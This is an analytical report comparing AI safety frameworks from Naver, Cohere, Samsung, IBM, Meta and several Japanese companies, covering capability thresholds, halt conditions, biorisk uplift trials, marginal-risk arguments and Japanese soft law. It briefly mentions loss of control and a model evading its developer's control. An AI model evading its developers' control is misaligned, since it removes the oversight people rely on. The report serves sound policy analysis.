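Naver has disclosed more about its use of version 2.0 than it committed to disclose under the original framework, which included no promise to publish the results of the quarterly evaluations. It used CHEC 2.0 to review AI Tab, its conversational search service, from design to launch. In September 2026 it published a progress report with examples of how it has applied the framework to its services, according to 정 (2026), *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*, an article for the news agency Newspim.

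### A shopping agent under both versions

Naver launched a test version of the shopping agent in February 2026. It suggests product features to look for and offers buying guides, at first mainly for electronics, household and lifestyle goods, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Launches AI Agent That Helps With Personalized Shopping*. In the plan Naver presented in November 2025, the agent would draw on a customer's searches and past purchases. The Asia Business Daily's *'Agent N' Assists with Search and Shopping on Naver* gives the example of a man in his twenties looking for running clothes.

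Under the 2024 framework, Naver would mainly assess the model behind the agent. It would check whether the model was due for its loss-of-control evaluation, which is unrelated to shopping. It would then have to ensure that customers couldn't use the agent to access the model's special abilities, such as knowledge of biochemical substances. If its testers got dangerous instructions out of the agent, Naver would have to fix the problem before launching it. Otherwise, it could launch the agent and monitor it. An agent that pushed customers towards overpriced goods would pass unless Naver decided to count this as misuse.

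Under version 2.0, the review would cover the risks of using the agent for shopping. An agent that recommends a heater with a known fire risk endangers users' physical safety, and one that favours overpriced goods harms their economic interests. Showing worse offers to older customers would be unjust discrimination. Sellers who no longer appear in the recommendations might count as members of the service ecosystem. Shopping doesn't look like a high-impact use, so the agent probably belongs in the general domain. If it covered a broad range of products, it would get the middle grade. Naver would have to arrange safety measures before launch, test the agent for harmful or inaccurate output, tell users about the AI and collect their complaints.

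An ordinary customer is much more likely to suffer from one of these problems than from a biochemical attack, so version 2.0 is more useful for this service. It is weaker if Naver puts a far more capable model behind the same agent, one that could help a novice make a pathogen. The 2024 framework would require Naver to block that ability or withhold the agent, while version 2.0 does not specifically require Naver to look for it. A careful reviewer could raise it as a threat to the physical safety of members of society, but a team checking a shopping service has little reason to test for it.

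### Provisions with no counterpart in 2026

| 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Loss of control is a named risk | No mention; Naver will examine newly defined risks as agents become more independent |
| Evaluation every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance | Evaluation before and after launch, with no interval and no link to training computation |
| "Do not deploy" for special-purpose systems with a high need for guardrails | Impact assessment before launch for the top grade, evaluation afterwards |
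| Withhold general-purpose systems until the risk is low enough | Safety measures before launch; Naver judges the service against its own unpublished standards |
| Only authorised users get special-purpose systems | None |
| Block special abilities in general-purpose systems | None |

For a comparison with capability-threshold frameworks, the most important change is that Naver no longer promises in writing to withhold a service that fails its evaluations badly. Its managers would presumably still delay such a service, and Naver still says it uses evaluation results to determine whether a service meets its safety standards. METR's finding that Naver had conditions for halting deployment and the 10% score from Stelling and colleagues both apply to the 2024 document.

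Naver's partners have changed too. In 2024 it planned to work closely with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, and with safety institutes, the UN and the OECD. In version 2.0 it names South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a Korean standards association and the UN Global Compact, and no longer mentions the Frontier Model Forum.

Naver hasn't said that it stopped the quarterly evaluations. It now calls the 2024 framework a "Beta" version, which suggests that version 2.0 supersedes it, but the company may continue the tests internally. The posted copy of the 2024 framework names the AI Safety Center as its manager, so someone edited the file after the centre opened in March 2026. Outsiders can no longer be sure which of the old promises Naver considers binding.

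### Naver's reasons and other people's inferences

Naver gives three reasons for the change. First, it is building AI into its existing services, a strategy it calls On-Service AI, and the same model can need different safeguards in different services. Second, it now combines internal and external models of various sizes, whereas in 2024 a service typically relied on a single large model. Third, the AI Basic Act, which sets duties for high-impact uses and for models above a compute threshold, took effect on 22 January 2026.

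The second reason is the best argument against the old timetable. Naver can't evaluate another company's model during training and may not know how much computation the supplier used, so a sixfold trigger is hard to apply. Naver could still test an external model before connecting it to a service. The argument also doesn't apply to HyperCLOVA X, which Naver trains itself.

All three reasons support adding a review of services, but none requires Naver to remove the review of models. Naver writes that safety management has to extend from the model to the service, which implies doing both. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, told a forum in Seoul on 8 July that the challenge now includes "how to safely design and operate services used by tens of millions" (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*).

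The Korean press mostly repeated this account. Lee's article and 박's Herald Business article, *네이버, AI탭 안전성까지 챙긴다…'ASF 2.0' 공개*, quote Song but nobody outside the company, and don't mention that the quarterly evaluations and the rule against deployment are gone. Lee writes that Naver replaced a single standard centred on performance with one that considers context, use and impact. That understates the 2024 framework, which already sorted systems by use and whose Korean text explicitly covered services as well as models. No independent experts have published a reaction, so the view that version 2.0 is a retreat is based on comparing the two documents.

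Naver's business offers another possible explanation for the change of framework, though the company doesn't cite it. Three days before the launch, Lee (2026) reported that Naver was concentrating on combining AI with its search, shopping, places and booking services instead of competing with the largest technology companies on general-purpose models. According to Digital Today, commerce brought in 1.05 trillion won in the last quarter of 2025, about a third of Naver's revenue, and grew by 36% in a year. Bad recommendations and dishonest sellers are therefore everyday risks to Naver's income.

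Naver's focus on applications therefore explains well what it added in 2026, but explains less well what it removed, because the company still develops models. It announced a new sovereign AI strategy in November 2025 and released its reasoning model in December. In June 2026, a month before version 2.0, its chairman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced a partnership to build a gigawatt-scale "AI factory". Microsoft and Amazon also serve business customers, yet they have thresholds and build frontier models. Application focus may lead a company to drop model-level promises only when its models also trail the leaders.

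Wide public use didn't push Naver towards thresholds either. According to 박, AI Tab passed four million users about two months after its test launch in April 2026. But AI Tab is an assistant that finds products and places, and Naver wrote its new rules for the harms such an assistant can cause.

### Four other Korean companies

Comparing Naver with other Korean companies helps separate its own circumstances from the habits of South Korean regulation. On 22 May 2024, the day after the Seoul commitments were announced, fourteen companies agreed to the Seoul AI Business Pledge (called the Seoul Corporate Pledge in some reports), including six Korean ones, Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT, LG AI Research and Samsung Electronics. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, described the pledge as a "voluntary commitment", according to The Korea Times (2024).

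The pledge requires less than the Seoul commitments. The text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) commits the companies to internal governance and risk management policies that identify risks, feed test results back into development and deal with safety incidents. The companies also promise to work on marking AI-generated content, support smaller firms and offer services for disadvantaged people. The pledge sets no threshold, halt condition or publication deadline. Its signatories "recognize" the Seoul commitments and say they will work in line with them, so Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG endorsed in general terms what Naver and Samsung had signed in detail.

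By October 2024, when 장 and colleagues compared them, the four companies had the following in place.

| Company | Published principles | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao | Guidelines for responsible AI (2023) | A technology ethics committee, where the technology chiefs of Kakao's affiliates meet monthly |
| SK Telecom | "T.H.E. AI" governance principles (2024) | An AI governance team under a senior executive |
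| KT | AI ethics principles (2023) | A Responsible AI Center (2024) for policy, research and managing levels of risk |
| LG AI Research | Ethics principles based on five values, including fairness and safety | An ethics committee, an ethics office and a working group for LG's affiliates |

None of these, as 장 and colleagues describe them, sets a capability threshold. KT's plan to manage levels of risk sounds closest to one, but 장 and colleagues don't report what the levels are.

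LG AI Research had the most developed procedure. It analyses each project for possible harms and ranks them, putting the most serious and hardest to solve first. In a project to make customer service more efficient, the researchers looked for sensitive personal data and hateful language in the training material, removed abusive text and planned an automatic filter. Staff can use the ranking to decide what to fix first, but it doesn't set a level of harm at which a project would be cancelled. On the day of the pledge, LG also agreed to develop an online course on AI ethics with UNESCO (LG, 2024), so it was taking part in the international discussion, but on ethics.

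장 and colleagues found that Korean companies were mostly still issuing ethics guidelines, while foreign companies had begun to combine rules with technical measures. They also found that Korean companies assess risk by a project's purpose, whereas foreign ones focus on malicious uses of general-purpose AI. Their comparison is two years old, and any of the four companies may have published something different since.

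Naver's June 2024 document named loss of control and biochemical weapons and included a rule against deployment, which none of the other four companies' documents did. This difference suggests that South Korea's regulatory culture does not decide what companies publish. Technical strength is also unlikely to explain the difference, at least between Naver and LG AI Research. LG's Exaone 4.0 was only one point behind Naver's model on the Intelligence Index in December 2025, although that is a rough guide to the companies' positions in mid-2024.

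The clearest difference between Naver and LG is that Naver had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a specific promise to publish a framework, while LG had signed only the pledge. This supports the invitation explanation, but it is a single pair of companies, and LG may have declined an invitation. Naver's plan to sell models to foreign governments could also have made it more eager both to sign and to publish.

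Regulatory culture better explains version 2.0. Naver now assesses risk by the purpose and setting of each service, much as the other Korean companies were doing in 2024, and it takes its definition of the special domain directly from Korean law. The Seoul commitments were specific enough that Naver produced a model-risk framework in four weeks, but they carried no penalty for replacing it. If this explanation is right, a Korean law that named capability thresholds would probably lead Naver to restore them to its framework.

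## Cohere, Samsung and IBM: signatories that published a different kind of document

Naver's first framework at least had a rule for withholding a model. Cohere, Samsung Electronics and IBM made the same promise in Seoul, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the documents they presented in February 2025 specified no dangerous capability that would trigger safeguards or a halt. All three were invited and accepted, so a missing invitation can't explain what they wrote. Cohere's document is the most useful for testing the other explanations, because Cohere gave its reasons.

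### Cohere's argument

Cohere builds language models that businesses and governments use for work such as customer support, searching financial records and analysing contracts. Some customers run the models on their own servers, where Cohere can't see what they do with them. Cohere (2025) announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025, the last day of the French summit, and linked it to the Seoul commitments. In the same announcement, Cohere told customers that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

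Other developers set thresholds for capabilities such as autonomous research or help with biological weapons, and treat a model as unacceptably risky once it reaches them. In its framework, Cohere gives two reasons for leaving such catastrophic capabilities out of its launch decisions. One is that studies of whether they will emerge and cause real harm use immature methods and often lack a clear threat model. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", such as biased output and security holes in the software it ships to customers.

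The other reason is Cohere's view that a model's danger depends on who uses it, in which product and with what data. Cohere therefore rates the likelihood and severity of each harm in a business setting. It gives four examples.

| Harm | Business setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
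| Child sexual abuse material | Someone prompts a writing assistant for it | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Someone prompts a model for code that could spread it | Low | High to very high |

This ordering is probably right for most of Cohere's customers. A bank that uses a model to sort job applications is much more likely to treat some applicants unfairly than to have an employee who writes malware, and a framework about pathogens wouldn't help with either problem.

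Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on a launch to the chief scientist. The company's "bright line" is that its tests must show no significant regression from the models it has already launched. If they show one, Cohere investigates and fixes it before release. This condition can hold a model back, and staff can apply it more easily than a phrase like "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

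But it compares a new model only with Cohere's earlier ones. Suppose the old model refuses 95% of requests for help with a pathogen and gives useless answers to the rest. The new model also refuses 95%, but its answers to the other 5% would work. The refusal score hasn't changed, so the new model passes even though it is dangerous. A long series of declines, each too small to count as significant, would also pass.

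### The malware rating when the weights are public

Cohere rates malware as unlikely because enterprises typically control how their systems are used. An employee who asks the office assistant for malware is using a known account on equipment the employer can monitor, and can lose their job for it. Cohere also lets customers set the model to a strict mode, uses filters that catch some unsafe requests, and revokes the access of abusive accounts where it can see how people use the model. In private deployments, it relies on the customer to monitor use.

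None of this stops a person who has downloaded the model's parameters. There is no employer and no account to revoke. The user can leave out any filter that runs separately from the model and train the model further until it stops refusing. The possible damage is as severe as before. Cohere accepts that the same model would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot, and a download has fewer controls than a chatbot. Cohere's own method therefore requires a new rating for malware, and its reason for the "low" rating no longer applies.

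Cohere's research lab had released the parameters of the Command R model in 2024, before the company wrote its framework. Cohere has since released Command A+, which it describes as its most powerful language model yet, as open source. According to Openflows' *Cohere Releases Powerful Open-Source Model as Secure Alternative*, which summarises a BetaKit article of 22 May 2026, the company presents the release as a secure alternative to the concentration of open-source AI in China.

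If enterprise focus were the main reason Cohere's framework lacks thresholds, the public release of its best model, Command A+, should have prompted a revision. METR listed no update to the framework by December 2025, and Cohere doesn't appear to have replaced version 1.0 since the release, although it promised updates. This counts against that explanation, though a company may take more than a few months to rewrite a policy.

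Cohere could still defend a low rating by arguing that criminals already have models that write malware, or that Command A+ isn't good enough at it to matter. But these arguments are about marginal risk and distance from the frontier, and a company could make them regardless of who its customers are.

### Samsung and IBM

Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* describes how the company manages AI that runs on consumer devices. Staff check training data for quality and privacy problems, and score each model on public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness. They also attack the model in an isolated test environment to find weaknesses. If they succeed, the developers consider remedies such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the evaluators plan a second test. Under the framework, no result obliges Samsung to cancel a product.

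Samsung's *AI Ethics* page, last updated on 26 June 2026, presents the company's framework as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a looser standard that the framework does meet. The page still links to the same framework but doesn't mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Samsung doesn't argue that its on-device models fall outside the commitments' definition of frontier AI, although it had a good argument for this because models that fit on a phone are small. The page also describes checks for misuse and "dangerous information", and a governance council that reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive.

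IBM came closer to acknowledging what it had signed. In *Trustworthy AI at scale* (7 February 2025), it wrote that its governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". The evidence it offered, mostly older than the post, included its ethics principles and an October 2024 guide to its Granite models, which covers data preparation, training, evaluation and later improvements. IBM treats AI as a tool whose performance depends on how people develop, train and use it. A company with this view will naturally write rules for how a model is used rather than look for a level of ability that is dangerous in itself.

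Like Cohere, IBM sells to companies and governments and also releases open models. It argues that openness makes models safer because more people can find and patch their vulnerabilities. This is a good argument about flaws that users want fixed, but someone who wants a model to write malware won't install the patch, and IBM can't recall their copy.

IBM has since added to this practice but kept the same approach. It now describes a Responsible Technology and Governance Framework, which it implements through its existing governance programme, education initiatives and software tools. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page, Granite's management system is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. IBM also offers Granite Guardian, a free set of models that detect risks in prompts and answers. Customers can use them to protect their own services,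 but those who download Granite don't have to run them.

Samsung and IBM didn't say why they left out thresholds, so several explanations fit their documents about equally well. Only Cohere wrote down its doubt, and did so in terms that later evidence can test.

### Evidence on biological uplift since 2024

When Cohere dismissed the research on biological risk, it linked to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 paper by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere. The paper reviewed studies of the dangers from language models that supply information and plans, and from specialised AI tools that help design biological agents. It found the research young and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

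Cohere argued that this literature had mostly studied access to information, although an attacker must also obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory. It also argued that researchers had not systematically compared language models with other sources, such as the internet. If these criticisms are right, they affect nearly every published framework, because the frameworks' biological thresholds are typically slight variations on the same one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

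A trial published in February 2026 came close to what Cohere had asked for. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Together, the tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. About 5% of those with language models completed the core workflow, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

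The smaller results, by contrast, favored the group with language models, which did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. Only a handful of people in either group finished the workflow, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on its main measure.

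The trial supports Cohere's scepticism in the case of novices using mid-2025 models. It doesn't show whether this holds for the much stronger models of 2026, or for people who already have laboratory training and need help with one difficult step.

Meanwhile, developers were deciding to treat their models as dangerous. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Neither company claimed to have proved that its model had reached the relevant capability threshold. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

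These decisions are therefore weak evidence of uplift, and they don't contradict the trial. They do show that the main disagreement is over the burden of proof. OpenAI adds safeguards when it can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, while Cohere waits until the risk is known or observable. Capability thresholds suit OpenAI's approach because a developer can test what a model can do without estimating how many people will try to misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds a "compelling compromise" for biosafety.

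Cohere's position has held up less well on cyber risk, where testers can check directly whether a model can break into software. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber in February 2026, again as a precaution, according to its system card. In September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, according to *Path to Astra*. Cohere can reasonably say that its own models are far less capable than Astra, but it can no longer easily call such abilities speculative.

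Cohere's rule also counts only risks that can be measured or observed, but Cohere doesn't promise to run uplift trials or tests of advanced hacking on its own models, a gap that better research won't close. It does submit its public models to outside red-teaming exercises and cooperate with government AI safety institutes, which might provide the evidence. Cohere would then have to decide how to respond without a threshold agreed in advance.

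### The marginal-risk argument

A follower can accept that these abilities are dangerous and still see no reason to restrict its own model. Let R(S) be the expected harm from misuse when wrongdoers can use a set S of models and other tools. The marginal risk of releasing a new model m is then

R(S with m added) − R(S).

Suppose S already contains a model at least as good as m for every harmful purpose and just as easy to obtain. Anyone who might misuse m could misuse the existing model instead, so the marginal risk of m is zero. Safeguards on m would cost the developer money and annoy honest customers without preventing any harm.

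The logic is sound, so the question is how often its conditions hold. The condition "just as easy to obtain" matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group planning an attack has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with a capable model. If the leader releases its model without safeguards, the chance is already 5%, and an equally capable model from a follower does not raise it.

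Now suppose the leader's safeguards block 90% of such groups, whose chance stays at the original 1%. The average chance is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%. If a follower releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the groups switch to it and the average chance rises by 3.6 percentage points, back to 5%. The leaders' frameworks therefore weaken the follower's excuse, because a leader that acts on a threshold makes its model harder to misuse.

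A follower's model adds little risk if somebody has already published the weights of an equally capable model, because anyone can remove that model's safeguards. This could be a good defence of Command A+, given the strong open-weight models from Chinese companies, but Cohere would have to show that those models match Command A+ on harmful tasks as well as on general benchmarks. A follower's downloadable model can also start to add risk after release, if a rival that sells access to a comparable model withdraws it.

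Another objection is that if two companies release equally capable models without safeguards, each can truthfully say that its own release added no risk given the other's, even though together they raised the chance of success from 1% to 5%. For this reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards collectively.

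The argument also applies only to misuse. A criminal needs one good model, so a second may not matter. But a model that evades its developer's control is dangerous even if a rival's model is equally unreliable, and each additional one adds to the total risk.

Followers can reasonably object that an absolute baseline, such as OpenAI's tools of 2021, will eventually catch models that don't affect what criminals can do, because better ones have been free for years. If one careful company then withholds its model, users will go to a less careful supplier. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release if the company compares its model with what criminals can actually obtain, taking safeguards into account. But it is a poor reason for having no policy, because a company has to test its own model before it can know that a rival's is equally dangerous.

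### How one phrase in Meta's framework excluded followers

A developer can build marginal risk into the wording of its thresholds. Meta's framework, published on 3 February 2025, rated a model critical, its highest category, if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the listed threat scenarios (Meta, 2025). Meta defined this to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

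So if a rival already sells a model that can guide a small, unskilled group through making a known biological weapon, an equally capable model from Meta doesn't count as critical. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* raised this problem within days of the framework's publication. It also asked whether a model would still be unique if a small group of human experts could design the weapon.

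The lower category, high, required only "significant uplift", but Meta defined uplift studies as comparisons with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If the comparison group uses the rival's model, Meta's model gives no uplift. The framework's scope was another obstacle, because it covered only outcomes that nobody could already achieve with existing tools.

Meta changed much of this on 7 April 2026, in the second version, now called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

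| Provision | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models (the formal definition says exceed) | Those likely to surpass Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones in a risk area, or to equal one that Meta has already judged dangerous; also any trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Outcomes covered | Impossible with existing tools | Impossible with existing tools if general-purpose AI is left out |
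| Main test | "Uniquely enable" for critical, "significant uplift" for high | "Substantially contribute", meaning that the model is a material factor |
| Response at critical | Stop development | Continue only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Comparison group in uplift studies | Has existing AI models | Has existing AI models |

Under the new wording, a follower can cross the main threshold because two companies' models can both be material factors in the same scenario. Meta's model in the example above could reach the high category, and Meta could then deploy it only after showing that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. The new version covers more models, but Meta has also softened its response to critical ones.

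Meta has kept some of its old reasoning. It can still rate a model critical for uniquely enabling a scenario, although it can now also do so if a model could contribute to one during development. Uplift studies still include existing AI models in the comparison group, so a follower's model could show no uplift. Meta's cyber rules avoid this problem by using an absolute score that doesn't depend on how rivals' models perform. If a model solves at least 75% of simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high and won't deploy it until it has passed harder tests.

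The 2025 wording was also easy for any company behind the frontier to adopt. Cohere, Samsung and IBM could have set thresholds that their models were almost certain never to cross, and so technically kept their promise. Meta published only four days before IBM and eight before Cohere, which left little time to copy it, but Cohere, Samsung and IBM have all had more than a year since. The burden of complying is therefore unlikely to explain their choice. Cohere's stated reason, that the scenarios lack evidence, fits its choice better.

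## Japan: voluntary codes and a promotion law

If soft law keeps companies from writing capability thresholds, the effect should be clearest in Japan. The Japanese government started the main international code of conduct for advanced AI, and by November 2025 nine Japanese companies had published reports on how they apply it, more than from any other country. None of the nine had signed the Seoul commitments. If the soft-law explanation is right, Japanese developers will do what the code recommends and little more.

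### The Hiroshima code

Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process at that year's summit. In October the G7 leaders endorsed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists eleven actions for developers of the most advanced systems. The code covers much the same dangers as the American frameworks. Under the code, developers should consider whether a model makes it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helps to find and exploit security flaws, or can copy itself. They should also consider bias, disinformation, and an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city. A Japanese company that has read the code therefore knows about these scenarios.

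The code has loose versions of four of the five parts of a full framework. It lists threats, recommends testing at several points before release, and recommends reducing the risks that testing finds. It also has a kind of halt condition, since organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "facilitate terrorism" or pose substantial risks to safety. It lacks the fifth part, a capability threshold, because the governments didn't specify how much help with a pathogen is substantial or which test would reveal it.

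Two phrases make it easy for a company to do less. Developers commit to devote attention to the listed risks "as appropriate", so a company that considers its model too weak to help anyone build a weapon can skip those tests and still follow the code. The G7 also presented the code as something to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so a company could reasonably expect a ministry to set the exact limits later.

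### Reporting on the code

The G7 promised tools for checking whether companies follow the code, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built one. According to Brookings, the OECD tested a reporting framework in the summer of 2024 and launched it in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire, which had 39 questions in its first version, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is how the reporting organisation defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". A company could answer by describing its capability thresholds, or whatever it does instead if it has none.

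The OECD states on the page listing the reports that it does not review or verify them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea have all filled in the questionnaire, and a form that suits all three is unlikely to require pathogen tests. On 28 May 2026 the OECD replaced its free-text form with version 2.0, which is partly multiple choice and meant to attract smaller organisations. By then 57 organisations had said they would take part, according to a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

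The OECD expects companies to update their reports about once a year, but little happens to those that stop. NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Rakuten, KDDI and Hitachi all published new reports on 2 October 2026, while Preferred Networks and SoftBank still had only their April 2025 reports, which remain on the list.

Companies take part mainly for their reputation. At a Tokyo event in November 2025, recorded by Tokyo College (2026), a research institute at the University of Tokyo, an official described the hope that voluntary reporting would build trust, which would lead to business value. In a handbook from Tokyo College (2025), NTT said that taking part in the Hiroshima process had brought it meetings with officials and legislators, press coverage, a reputation for managing AI risk well, and more authority over its own subsidiaries abroad. A company can get these benefits without committing to stop any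 activity.

### Japan's domestic rules

Two ministries published the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The guidelines apply principles such as safety, fairness, privacy and transparency to companies that develop, provide or use AI. Under the guidelines, developers of advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima code.

Parliament enacted the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of the Act is about what the state should do to encourage AI research and use. Businesses must cooperate with government measures. The state can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance or advice, but it can't fine them under the Act. The Act has no capability threshold, and no compute threshold like those in South Korea and the European Union. The government has since approved an AI Basic Plan under the Act (Ishikawa, Sakurada and colleagues,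 *Japanese policy and regulatory developments*, 2026).

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), founded in February 2024, writes testing guides and works on standards but is not a regulator. Its recent work includes software that companies can use to run safety evaluations. Japan AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026), from the task force in charge of this work, lists harm to users and society as a concern, alongside reputational risk for developers and providers. Reputational risk gives a company reason to prevent embarrassing chatbot behavior, but it is a poor guide to the danger from a model that would help one customer in a million make a weapon, because the model would not embarrass the company until that happened.

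| Instrument | What a model developer should do | If the developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Test for listed risks, including weapons and hacking; reduce them; publish reports on significant releases | No penalty |
| Hiroshima reporting (2025) | Answer the OECD's questionnaire about once a year | The company is absent from the list, or its old report stays there |
| AI Guidelines for Business (2024) | Apply the principles and, for advanced systems, the Hiroshima code | No penalty |
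| AI Promotion Act (2025) | Cooperate with government measures | Possible guidance or advice from the state, no fine |
| AI Safety Institute guides | Use the recommended test methods | No penalty |

Other Japanese laws still apply, so a company whose system leaks personal data or infringes copyright can face legal consequences. But no Japanese rule requires a developer to find out whether its model could help with a biological weapon.

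### Preferred Networks

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that designs AI chips, trains its own PLaMo language models, so it can't point to a foreign developer as responsible for testing. It comes closer than the other developers to the pattern the soft-law explanation predicts. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company says it defines and classifies risks "based on established guidelines such as the AI Guidelines for Business and QA4AI". QA4AI is a Japanese set of quality guidelines for AI products.

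The report has no capability threshold and doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons. When asked how it tests whether a model is ready to leave development, the company wrote: "We are considering implementing red team testing for our LLM products." (Red teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can be made to do.) Elsewhere in the report, the company says it carries out such tests as necessary, so its practice in April 2025 is unclear. It also planned to use a Japanese dataset of questions that need careful answers, a benchmark for social bias and a list of common security flaws in language-model applications. A model could do well on all of these and still give competent help with a pathogen.

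In slides from July 2025, Preferred Networks (2025) lists misuse of expert knowledge and criminal misuse, along with fairness and privacy, among the matters its internal governance should cover. The slides give no test or capability level for either kind of misuse. A risk and compliance committee chaired by the chief executive oversees this governance.

Preferred Networks also helps write the guidance it follows. According to its report, it sits on the economy ministry's study group for the AI Guidelines for Business and on several other government committees. It could propose a capability threshold for the guidelines or adopt one on its own. It has done neither and doesn't say why.

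### NTT

NTT, Japan's former telephone monopoly, has a firmer rule. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company classifies AI projects as limited, high, or unacceptable risk, and commits to refusing those it considers unacceptable. But staff assign the level with a checklist, based on the project's intended use.

Suppose a later NTT model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and an insurer wants to use it to summarise claims. Under the checklist as NTT described it, staff would rate the risk of summarising claims, which might count as high because it affects people's money. They would have no particular reason to ask what else the model could do. NTT would prohibit a project to develop a weapon, but nobody would submit such a project for review. For language models offered to the general public, NTT does seek red teaming by an outside organisation.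 The testers might find the problem by chance, but the company doesn't say what they should look for.

On its governance page, NTT describes AI risks as "potential fines from legal violations, contract violations, social and ethical criticism, and so on". This helps explain the design, because these are risks to NTT that staff can estimate from a contract and a use case, and they don't depend much on how capable the model is.

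NTT's models may also be too weak for capability thresholds to matter yet. NTT (2026) presents the updated tsuzumi 2 as a compact model that runs on a single graphics processor and reads Japanese business documents with charts and tables. NTT says its research aims for strong Japanese-language ability at a small fraction of the size of a model like GPT-4. Either its distance from the frontier or its focus on business customers would be enough to explain the missing thresholds, whatever the culture of Japanese regulation, but NTT gives neither as a reason.

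According to its report, NTT bases its risk definitions on the European Union's AI Act as well as on Japan's guidelines. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Fujitsu says that its tool for understanding ethical risks classifies them according to European ethics guidelines. Japanese companies evidently adopt foreign standards when they find them useful, which counts against the idea that they mainly follow their own government's codes. The standards these two chose cover how people use AI and whom it treats unfairly, which suits companies that build systems for clients.

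### Sakana AI

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up founded in 2023, is the strongest evidence that weak models are not the only reason Japanese developers lack thresholds. In June 2026 it released Fugu, a language model trained to divide a task among other companies' models and combine their answers. The company claims in *Sakana Fugu* that the larger version, Fugu Ultra, matches Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on demanding benchmarks without using either model.

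A month later, Sakana AI released a version for security work. *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports a success rate of 86.9% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can analyse large codebases and confirm real vulnerabilities. It calls this comparable to GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview. Sakana compared its own figure with figures from its rivals, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test. But if Sakana believes the comparison, it can't also believe that its system was far behind the frontier in July 2026.

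In the same announcement, Sakana comes closest to giving a reason for having no threshold. It complains of "a lot of fearmongering about the cyber capabilities of frontier models" and argues that large organisations with access to such a model still struggle to find and fix flaws in their systems, because they lack specialists and the model produces false alarms. That is a sensible warning to a bank that expects a subscription to solve its security problems, but it doesn't establish much about attackers. Although attackers also have to deal with false alarms, they need only one flaw that works, while a defender must fix every serious one.

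Sakana does have safeguards. Customers must apply to use Fugu-Cyber and describe what they want it for, and staff review each application. Sakana AI's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since June, forbids customers to use its service to develop weapons, including chemical and biological ones, or to break into other people's systems. A capability-threshold framework would bind Sakana itself, but the company hasn't published what test result would make it tighten these controls or withdraw the product. Customers also need written approval for security evaluations and other experiments, so an outside evaluator would have to ask Sakana first.

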